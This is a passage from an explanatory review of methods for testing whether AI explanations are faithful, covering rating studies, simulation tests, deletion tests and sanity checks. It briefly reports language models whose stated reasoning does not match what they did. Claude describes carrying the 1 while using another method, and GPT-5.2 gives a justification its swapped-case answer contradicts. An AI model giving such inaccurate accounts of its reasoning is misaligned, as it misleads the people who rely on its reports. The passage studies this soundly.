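To estimate *h* and *u*, an evaluator needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known from another source. The lender could build small models with rules it chose, write true and false explanations of each, and show them to the kind of people who receive its letters. If *h* were 80 per cent and *u* were 20 per cent, the lender could probably detect the difference with about a dozen explanations of each kind. If *u* were 75 per cent instead, it would need about 1,100 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent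 significance level. Few published studies do anything like this, but several provide part of the answer.

### Explanations that say nothing

The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea of placebic information in 1978, when they found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. Shymanski, Brue and Sen first tried placebic explanations of AI advice on people solving chess puzzles. One group read messages such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have guessed because the program was recommending the move. Another group read that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. The two groups reported similar satisfaction, but the group with the informative messages did better on later puzzles.

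*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, tested 189 people in the United States on a subject that few of them knew anything about. Participants, in three groups of 63, chose the age at which each of a series of imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. After each of ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the correct age, taken from an online benefits calculator. One group saw nothing more, one also saw a placebic explanation, and one also saw an informative explanation. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation said that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The informative one said that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help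 and filled in a questionnaire.

Satisfaction with the AI agent was the average of participants' answers to three questions on a seven-point scale, including whether they had enjoyed the agent and whether its explanations satisfied them. The scores of the placebic and informative groups did not differ significantly. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter. They set the limit at half a point, and the scores narrowly met the test for equivalence (*p* = 0.048).

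The two groups did perform differently in the test scenarios. People who had read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic ones. The group without explanations averaged 2.87 years, a difference from the informative group that was not statistically significant, although the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

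The result was less clear for three other statements in the questionnaire, which asked about "explanatory power", such as whether the explanations had given helpful insight for future scenarios. The researchers could show neither that scores for placebic and informative explanations differed nor that they were equivalent. The informative explanations may have had a small advantage that 126 people were too few to confirm. People who made smaller errors also gave higher scores for explanatory power, whichever explanations they had read. Asking readers what they learned may therefore be more revealing than asking whether they were satisfied, but their answers partly reflect how well they thought they had done.

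Participants were also no more satisfied with the practice session when it included placebic explanations than when it included none. The researchers had expected any explanation to satisfy people more than no explanation.

The study also has limited bearing on faithfulness. The system was a calculator with known rules, and the researchers wrote the explanations. The placebic explanations were uninformative but not false, and Shymanski and colleagues treat false explanations as a separate matter. Their result shows that satisfied users may have learned nothing, but it doesn't show how satisfied people would be with explanation A, which is informative and wrong.

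*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to that case, because its explanations had no model to describe. Participants reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves, making either 95 or 70 per cent correct, and had drawn highlights that supposedly showed which parts of each picture the classifier had used. Some participants saw good highlights, on eyes, ears and snouts, and others saw bad ones, on the background or nondescript patches of fur. In preliminary tests, the researchers kept a highlight only if at least 80 per cent of ratings agreed that it was good or bad, as intended, and revised or dropped the rest. The good highlights were therefore rated highly even though they didn't show how any model worked.

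The highlights also affected how accurate people thought the imaginary classifier was. Participants who saw the bad highlights significantly underestimated how often it had been right, even though all participants had seen it get the same share of pictures right.

### Felt understanding before and after a test

People can also rate how well they understand the model after seeing an explanation. Chromik and colleagues tested how stable such ratings are. Participants played private lenders on an online platform, where an AI model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A table listed 16 loan requests at a time and used colours to show how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP scores. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision.

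Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant that they thought they also knew how the facts interacted. The table gives the average ratings.

| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
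| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online study, explanations modestly raised participants' average rating of their own understanding, from 4.33 to 4.75, but by the end it had fallen below its starting level. The supervised participants became less confident as soon as they had to put their understanding into words, while the online participants stayed confident until they saw their results. On average, the supervised group predicted 2.85 of eight outputs correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

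Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people thought they understood everyday devices until they had to explain them. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, the model and the method of explanation stayed the same, so the explanations were no less faithful at the end, but the online ratings fell by more than a point. The lender's average of 6.1 might also have been much lower if its readers had been asked to predict which applicants the model would refuse before giving their ratings.

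### Comparing ratings with measures of faithfulness

A more direct approach is to measure the faithfulness of many explanations and check whether people rate the more faithful ones higher. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation between faithfulness and ratings, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked eight participants directly about faithfulness. They looked at 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Each decision came in four versions, one with only the classifier's output and three with explanations written by a GPT model. Participants rated every version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, for a total of 9,600 ratings. The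 correlations between rated faithfulness and what Aziz calls ground-truth faithfulness were all below 0.03. When the GPT model was given SHAP scores to work from, participants rated its explanations as slightly more faithful, but they were no better at identifying which ones matched the ground truth.

This result is weaker support for Jacovi and Goldberg than it seems, because the ground truth consisted of words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. Those words show why people would call a text hateful, but the classifier may have relied on others. The thesis therefore shows that eight people's ratings of faithfulness didn't match other people's reasons. It doesn't show whether the ratings matched the words the classifier relied on.

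Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, compared people's ratings of steps in language models' chains of thought with a measure of how much the model relied on those steps. For each step, they altered the model to make it "unlearn" the step's information, then measured how much less probable its original answer became. A large drop suggests that the model relied on that information. Fifteen graduate students who knew the field then rated 100 steps from 1 to 5 for how well each supported the model's answer.

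The correlation between the ratings and the effect of unlearning was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose removal had made the original answer more probable. Even at 0.27, one measure accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. This estimate is rough, partly because only one person rated each step, so individual quirks could have hidden part of a real relationship. The raters were also judging whether a step supported the answer, and a step can be a good argument for an answer without being the model's reason for giving it. Still, the correlation was positive, so ratings from knowledgeable people may carry a little information about what a model relied on.

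More encouragingly, Yeo and colleagues found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, on the two tasks for which they measured both. They studied six versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model, in three sizes, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. Each model answered 100 examples of each task and explained each answer after giving it. The researchers scored faithfulness by checking whether the same internal states mattered for the answer and the explanation. On one of the two tasks, recognising statements that defy common sense, average faithfulness ranged from −0.06 for the smallest model without the extra training to 0.51 for the largest model with it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

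Yeo and colleagues urge caution because each correlation is based on only six models. The correlations also compare different models, not different explanations of the same model. Larger size and better training could improve plausibility and faithfulness separately, so the correlations don't show that the more plausible of two explanations of one model is more likely to be faithful, which is what the lender needs to know about A and B.

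The plausibility scores also came from a language model, GPT-4o. It was given the question, the answer, the explanation and some good explanations written by people, but not Gemma's internal states. Yeo and colleagues defend this choice by citing an earlier study in which human and model preferences agreed closely. That would make GPT-4o a reasonable substitute for human raters, but they can't see Gemma's internal states either. GPT-4o may also have weaknesses of its own. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and another language model judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Their confidence was about the same whether they were given the right explanation or one that belonged to a different forecast.

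Any such correlation also depends on how the researchers measure faithfulness. The small Gemma model that scored −0.06 on the common-sense task scored 0.82 by an older measure based on SHAP. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the general problem that different criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders. Some criteria define faithfulness by its effect on people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers who report a correlation between ratings and "faithfulness" should therefore state which measure they used, and preferably try more than one.

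### Models that reason as people expect

Some of these results are easier to reconcile if we consider how the model itself works. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that when a model reasons much as people would, a faithful explanation will also be plausible, so a measure of plausibility will favour faithful explanations over unfaithful ones. When a model reasons in a way that people find strange, a faithful explanation will sound strange too and get a low score, while an unfaithful one may score well or badly.

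Wang and Wang demonstrate this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. It adds up weighted pixels, so one can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to a decision. They changed the weights on the top left pixel, which lies outside the digit, so that it contributed more than any other. This raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so the classifier's decisions and its accuracy of 79.51 per cent stayed the same. They measured plausibility with the Pointing Game, an automated test of whether the most important pixel lies inside a box around the digit. The Pointing Game score fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the explanation was exactly right before and after the change.

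The rates *h* and *u* therefore depend on the kind of model. Suppose that when models reason as people expect, 80 per cent of faithful explanations and 20 per cent of unfaithful ones earn high ratings, and that the rates are reversed for other models. If 90 per cent of models reason as expected, the overall rates are 74 and 26 per cent, and a high rating raises the probability of faithfulness from 50 to 74 per cent. If half do, both rates are 50 per cent and a high rating leaves the probability at 50 per cent. If a quarter do, it lowers the probability to 35 per cent.

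An evaluator who treats ratings as evidence of faithfulness therefore needs an independent reason to think the model reasons as people expect. Often the explanation was supposed to show whether it does. People often ask the lender to explain a refusal because they suspect that the model is using something it shouldn't, so the lender can't assume that the model reasons as they expect.

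## Testing whether users can predict the model

The lender could ask people to predict what the model will decide instead of asking them to rate the explanations. It can then run the model to check their predictions, so their scores would depend on the model as well as on their expectations. Researchers call this a simulation test because participants try to reproduce the model's behaviour in their heads.

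### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of the test in 2017. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking participants how to change the input to get a different output, but later researchers have usually stated a change and asked what the model would do. For example, the lender could show people a refused applicant with a low income and ask what the model would decide if the same person earned twice as much.

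Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed versions of both tests that isolate the effect of the explanation. Their forward test has four stages:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
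4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see up to 32 inputs, each with the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predict the output for the altered version. In the second, they do the same with an explanation of the original output beside each input.

Both tests measure the gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. The baseline is needed because people can often predict a model fairly well from common sense. If they get 88 per cent right without an explanation and 90 per cent right with one, the gain is two points. In the forward test, part of the gain could come from studying the examples twice. Comparison with a second group that restudied them without explanations would measure how much.

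Hase and Bansal added two controls. They used equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by solving the task themselves and assuming the model agreed. They also required a prediction for every case, because if participants could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covered only a few cases would look better than it was.

### Explanations that give the answer away

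The simplest forward test, which shows people an applicant's file and the explanation together and asks them for the decision, fails when the explanation gives the decision away. Explanation A reads "refused for low income", so everyone would answer "refused", even if the stated reason were false. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they explained. In their own tests, Hase and Bansal explained some cases and tested people on others. *ConSim* (2025), a procedure for testing explanations built from recognisable concepts, also withholds explanations in the final round for this reason.

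Sometimes predictors have to see the explanation along with the case, as when a language model writes a separate reason for each answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that controls for explanations that reveal the output directly. An evaluator can check for such leaks by showing some predictors the explanation without the input. If they can name the output from the explanation alone, a correct prediction is weak evidence that they learned anything about the model.

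Leaks can be hard to notice. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which a language model stands in for the user and predicts the output of the model being explained. The evaluator hides the category names so that the predictor can't rely on what it already knows about them. An "explanation" that merely named the category chosen by the model being explained beat every genuine method tested. The name helped the predictor work out what the hidden labels stood for, so the test rewarded an explanation with no information about how the model chose between them.

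### Cases that separate the candidate explanations

Suppose the lender avoids all these problems and tests people on 20 random applicants who resemble those in its records. Someone who believes explanation A and applies it perfectly has a 96% chance of predicting each decision correctly, and so will get 0.96 × 20 = 19.2 right on average. The lender would probably conclude that A had taught people how the model works.

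Explanation A gives wrong predictions only for the 4 per cent of applicants whose income and postcode point to different decisions. A random sample of 20 applicants has a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) of including none of them. If it includes none, people who believed A and people who believed B would give identical answers and all score full marks. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the lender would need 74 random applicants, the smallest *n* for which 1 − 0.96ⁿ is at least 0.95.

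Calculating the gain in accuracy doesn't solve this, because the gain depends on what people would have guessed without the explanation. If they would have guessed at random, explanation A raises their accuracy on randomly chosen applicants from 50 to 96 per cent. If they already expected the lender to decide by income, they would get 96 per cent right without A, and the gain would be zero.

The lender would learn far more from 20 applicants if it chose five with each combination of income and postcode. A believer in A would then get 10 right, no better than chance, while a believer in B would get all 20. Evaluators should therefore choose test cases on which the candidate explanations disagree. If the records contain too few such cases, the lender can invent applicants and run the model on them. This score won't show how often users will be right about ordinary applicants, so an evaluator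 who also cares about that should separately report the score from a random sample.

A test like this provides much stronger evidence than a rating. People who believed explanation A could not have learned from the lender's rating study that they were wrong, but in the balanced test half of their predictions would be incorrect.

But even a perfect score is evidence only that users' predictions match the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place forward simulation among the tests that assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful. Claude said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but it used a different method. Someone who believed Claude's explanation would still correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right.

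A poor score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the explanation is false or only that these readers couldn't apply it. For example, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that people couldn't predict much from even a complete list of a model's weights.

### Results with human predictors

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, using one model that judged film reviews and another that predicted people's incomes from census records. LIME raised the students' accuracy in predicting the model on census records by about 11 percentage points, from around 71 per cent. Explanations that compared the input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. No other method produced a clear gain in either type of test or data. The study could easily have missed moderate effects, since most estimates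 had a margin of error of about 10 points. The two gains should also be treated with some caution, because about one in 20 comparisons should look statistically significant by chance, and the study made 20.

Participants also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict who would get the counterfactual questions right. For the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

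Chen and colleagues extended counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in prose. For example, a reader of the explanation "eagles can fly because all birds can" will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers used language models to generate such follow-up questions, and paid people to work out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They then asked the original model the same questions. An explanation's precision is the share of implied answers that matched the model's own.

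On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then said it would not be hard to find pork belly there. Precision did reflect large differences in quality, falling from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected. But precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02, depending on the method of calculation).

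Chen and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped. A reader who knew only that GPT-4 was usually right on such questions might have predicted many of its answers. Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using questions from the same collection. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

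Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

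The results also depended on the type of follow-up question. When the researchers added background facts to the original question, explanations raised people's accuracy from 76 to 82 per cent. When they reversed one of its assumptions, accuracy was much lower, at 36 per cent without an explanation and 40 per cent with one. On questions written by GPT-3.5, explanations made people slightly less accurate. An evaluator could therefore make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different questions.

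### Language models as predictors

Human participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models to make the predictions. The largest such study is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested the explanations of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most of the questions came from real tables of data. For example, a model might use a patient's age, cholesterol and other details to judge whether the patient had heart disease, then explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for another patient in the table who differed in no more than two details. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects ranging from health and business to moral dilemmas.

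Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because the predictors already did well without them, the researchers also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

By this measure, explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. Some of the remaining gap is due to the models rather than the explanations, because a model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly. The researchers checked this on two models, and for one of them even an ideal predictor could have closed only 78 per cent of the gap.

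This is good evidence that the explanations contained useful information, but it doesn't show that people could use that information. In Hong and Roth's study, two language models also acted as predictors. The explanations improved the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker model's by about 31, compared with 2 for people. On the questions people also answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. If the lender wants to claim that applicants understand its model, it has to test them.

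It is also unclear how much of the information was specific to the model that wrote the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9 per cent of the gap and the substitutes closed 31.7 per cent. Across the five families tested, the models' own explanations closed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the gap than the substitutes did.

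The researchers take this small but consistent advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. Models with similar training may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so a substitute explanation could be roughly true of both. Or the substitute may only have reminded the predictor of relevant facts about heart disease.

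*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a larger difference with questions about short passages of text. Reading a Llama model's chain of thought improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from reasoning about the passage, which helped whichever model was answering. An evaluator who wants to show that an explanation reveals something specific to one model should therefore include explanations from other models as a control.

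*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports some bad failures despite the average gain. For about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

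### Predicting the effect of a deleted sentence

Readers naturally take a model's chain of thought as a record of how it reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced a later one. They used 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text before the target, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence differed greatly in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. They always took the model's most probable next word, so random variation couldn't have caused the difference. Another language model compared the sentences, and the researchers found no errors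 in a sample of 200 of its judgements.

Eighty participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. They saw the text up to the target sentence and had to choose the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the replacement sentence began. On average they got 29 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant got 48 per cent. People with scientific training, more experience of AI or longer response times did no better than the rest. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

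Agreement among participants was a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. The abstract gives the accuracy of these popular answers as 42 per cent, but the body of the paper gives it as 40 per cent. The correct figure must be 40 per cent, or 10 right answers, because no whole number out of 25 gives 42 per cent. Random guessing would get at least 10 right about 7 per cent of the time, so this result isn't clearly better than chance.

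How well this measures people's understanding depends on whether deleting a sentence is a fair test of its influence. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would choose the earlier sentence where the model restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

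The restatement may still have mattered. When the researchers deleted it, the model could get the figure from the original problem instead. Deletion fails to detect an influence whenever the text contains the same information elsewhere. The method also excludes the sentence immediately before the target, which is often the most obvious influence, because a model that has lost its last sentence will just write it again.

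Deletion can also exaggerate an influence. In another problem, a computer restarts partway through a download, and the target sentence is a question about whether the user loses all her progress. The method counts "First, let me break down the problem into parts." as an influence on that question. Without this sentence, the model wrote a near copy of it, "Let me break it down step by step," and might well have produced the question a little later. The method records a large change because it compares only what comes next.

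Participants knew the question was about deletion, so the study shows that they couldn't predict what deleting a sentence would do. That is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a transparent record of cause and effect. It is weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model solves the problem, because the model could write a different next sentence after a deletion and still follow the same method.

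### Better decisions without a better description

Helping people decide when to rely on a model is different from helping them predict it, though an explanation can do either. If a loan officer believes explanation B, she can predict every one of the model's refusals and still not know which applicants would have repaid. Jacovi and Goldberg show that people can also learn when to rely on a model without being able to predict it. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what a model supposedly relied on. The system highlights random but meaningful words when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong.

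Users of this system would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others. But the highlights describe nothing about how the model reached its answers, so they wouldn't help anyone predict what the model would do if one of the highlighted words changed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance on a task should not count as evidence of faithfulness, because any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions.

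Explanations can make decisions worse if they are just as convincing when the model is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested for this effect using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, and so could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each participant saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers.

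| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and the chain of thought didn't increase it at all. Both increased acceptance of right answers much more. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Each group made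 only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing arguments on both sides. But people clearly accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

The study also contains a real counterpart to the imaginary highlights. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote arguments for and against each answer after DeepSeek-R1 had given it. These arguments didn't describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer, yet people who read them judged the answers as accurately as people who read the full chain of thought. Participants said that the one-sided arguments, which DeepSeek-V3 also wrote, helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 produced while reaching it.

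## Testing the explanation against the model itself

To find out whether an explanation accurately describes a model, an evaluator has to experiment on the model. The evaluator can delete the part of the input that the explanation highlights, randomize the model's learned parameters, or change one input or internal state and observe the output. These tests don't require users' opinions, but each relies on an assumption that can be false.

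### Deleting the highlighted words

Many explanations highlight the words that supposedly led to the model's output. If the model relied on those words, it should become less sure of its output without them, and it should reach much the same output from those words alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original output for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

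comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Despite its name, the sufficiency score measures how far the model's predicted probability falls when it sees only the highlighted words.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative. Removing the highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. Keeping only the highlighted words lowers it to 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.50. The highlighted words explain little, since removing them barely changes the prediction and they don't produce it on their own. The low comprehensiveness would be ambiguous by itself, because the rest of the review might repeat the same information. But if it did, the highlighted words alone should have kept the probability high.

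Some methods give every word an importance score instead of highlighting a few. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. They also test random scores, since deleting almost any words may change a model's confidence. Sun deletes the same number of words for every method, so that a method can't do well just by highlighting more of the text.

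DeYoung and colleagues tried several methods on seven collections of texts. One method used the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each word feeds into the next stage of the computation. The table gives each method's results for film reviews and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the words people marked as reasons.

| Source of the importance scores | Match with people's choices | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
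|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven collections, but attention matched people's choices better in five. An evaluator who relied on agreement with people would often have preferred the method that did worse on this test of faithfulness. On a collection of fact-checking questions, attention did hardly better than random scores on either measure. LIME may have had an advantage, though, because, like the comprehensiveness test, it works by deleting words and watching the output.

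Deletion tests rely on the assumption that removing words removes only the information in them. The usual objection is that a review with words missing is unlike the model's training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is garbled. This could explain part of the drop from 0.90 to 0.40. A real lender's model would have the same problem with a blank postcode if it had been trained only on complete forms.

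Comparing with random deletions helps because random deletions garble the text too. Another option is to fill the gaps with words from other texts, but *ICE* (2026), which presents a procedure for testing explanations of language models, notes that those words may be associated with a particular answer. Every way of removing words has side effects, so *ICE* uses more than one.

Other researchers retrain the model on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this idea to a test called ROAR and describes a later finding that the shape of the removed region can reveal the right answer.

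Retraining also produces a different model. If the lender removed postcodes from its records and trained a new model to copy the old decisions, the new model could use income instead and reproduce 96 per cent of them. Postcode would look unimportant, although the original model uses nothing else. The result would show that income and postcode carry much the same information in these records, but not which of them the lender's existing model uses.

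### Randomizing what the model has learned

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this requirement to design two tests for saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier.

For the first test, they replaced the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random values, one layer after another. This destroyed everything the model had learned, so the maps should have changed. For the second, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This model had learned nothing about how pictures relate to their proper labels, so its maps should have differed from those of a model trained on the proper labels.

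Two of the methods tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how many of the classifier's layers were randomised. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people could easily find such a map convincing. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests.

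Some methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but a numerical comparison showed that the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone looking at such maps could mistake maps from a model trained on random labels for genuine explanations.

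The lender could run the same check on the software that writes its refusal letters. If the software still wrote "refused for low income" after the lender replaced its model with one that decided at random, the letters would not be describing the model.

A method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the randomization with pictures that contain more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures. The outcome therefore depends partly on the data, so an evaluator should run the test on the kind of input the explanations are meant for.

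Passing a test that changes the model's weights shows only that the explanation depends on those weights. A program that used the weights as a seed for picking random pixels would also pass, because changing the weights would change which pixels it picked.

### Meaningful labels for an untrained model

The same check works on the labels that researchers give to features inside language models. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few items in a large dictionary. There are often tens of thousands of features, so language models both write and check the labels. To check a label, a language model reads it alongside some passages with certain words marked, then picks the passages in which the feature was active on the marked words.

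The automated interpretability score is the share of correct answers, or a similar statistic. It stands in for a person's judgement that the feature has a meaning, which someone could make by reading the passages and agreeing that "Texas" fits them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for several language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights were random, sampling 100 features from each layer they tested. The scores were often similar, and in the largest model they overlapped, although a random version can't do anything useful with language.

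The labels for the random models may have been correct. A word normally enters a model as the same list of numbers each time it occurs, and even random weights can preserve that regularity. A feature of an untrained model may therefore respond reliably to one word, and a label that names the word will be correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random list of numbers for each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell close to chance. So the scores do measure whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, but a feature can have one without playing any part in a learned computation.

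Heap and colleagues also found that features of the random models tended to respond to one word or a handful, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, a difference the scores did not reflect. The gap in scores between trained and random models was larger in small models, and an earlier study of single-layer models had found that the scores separated the two quite well. So a high average score doesn't show that researchers have found what the model learned, but comparing it with the score for a random version of the same model can help.

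User evaluations could use the same comparison by showing people labels from a trained model and from a random copy. If people found both sets equally meaningful, their approval would not be evidence that the labels describe something the trained model had learned.

### Changing one thing at a time

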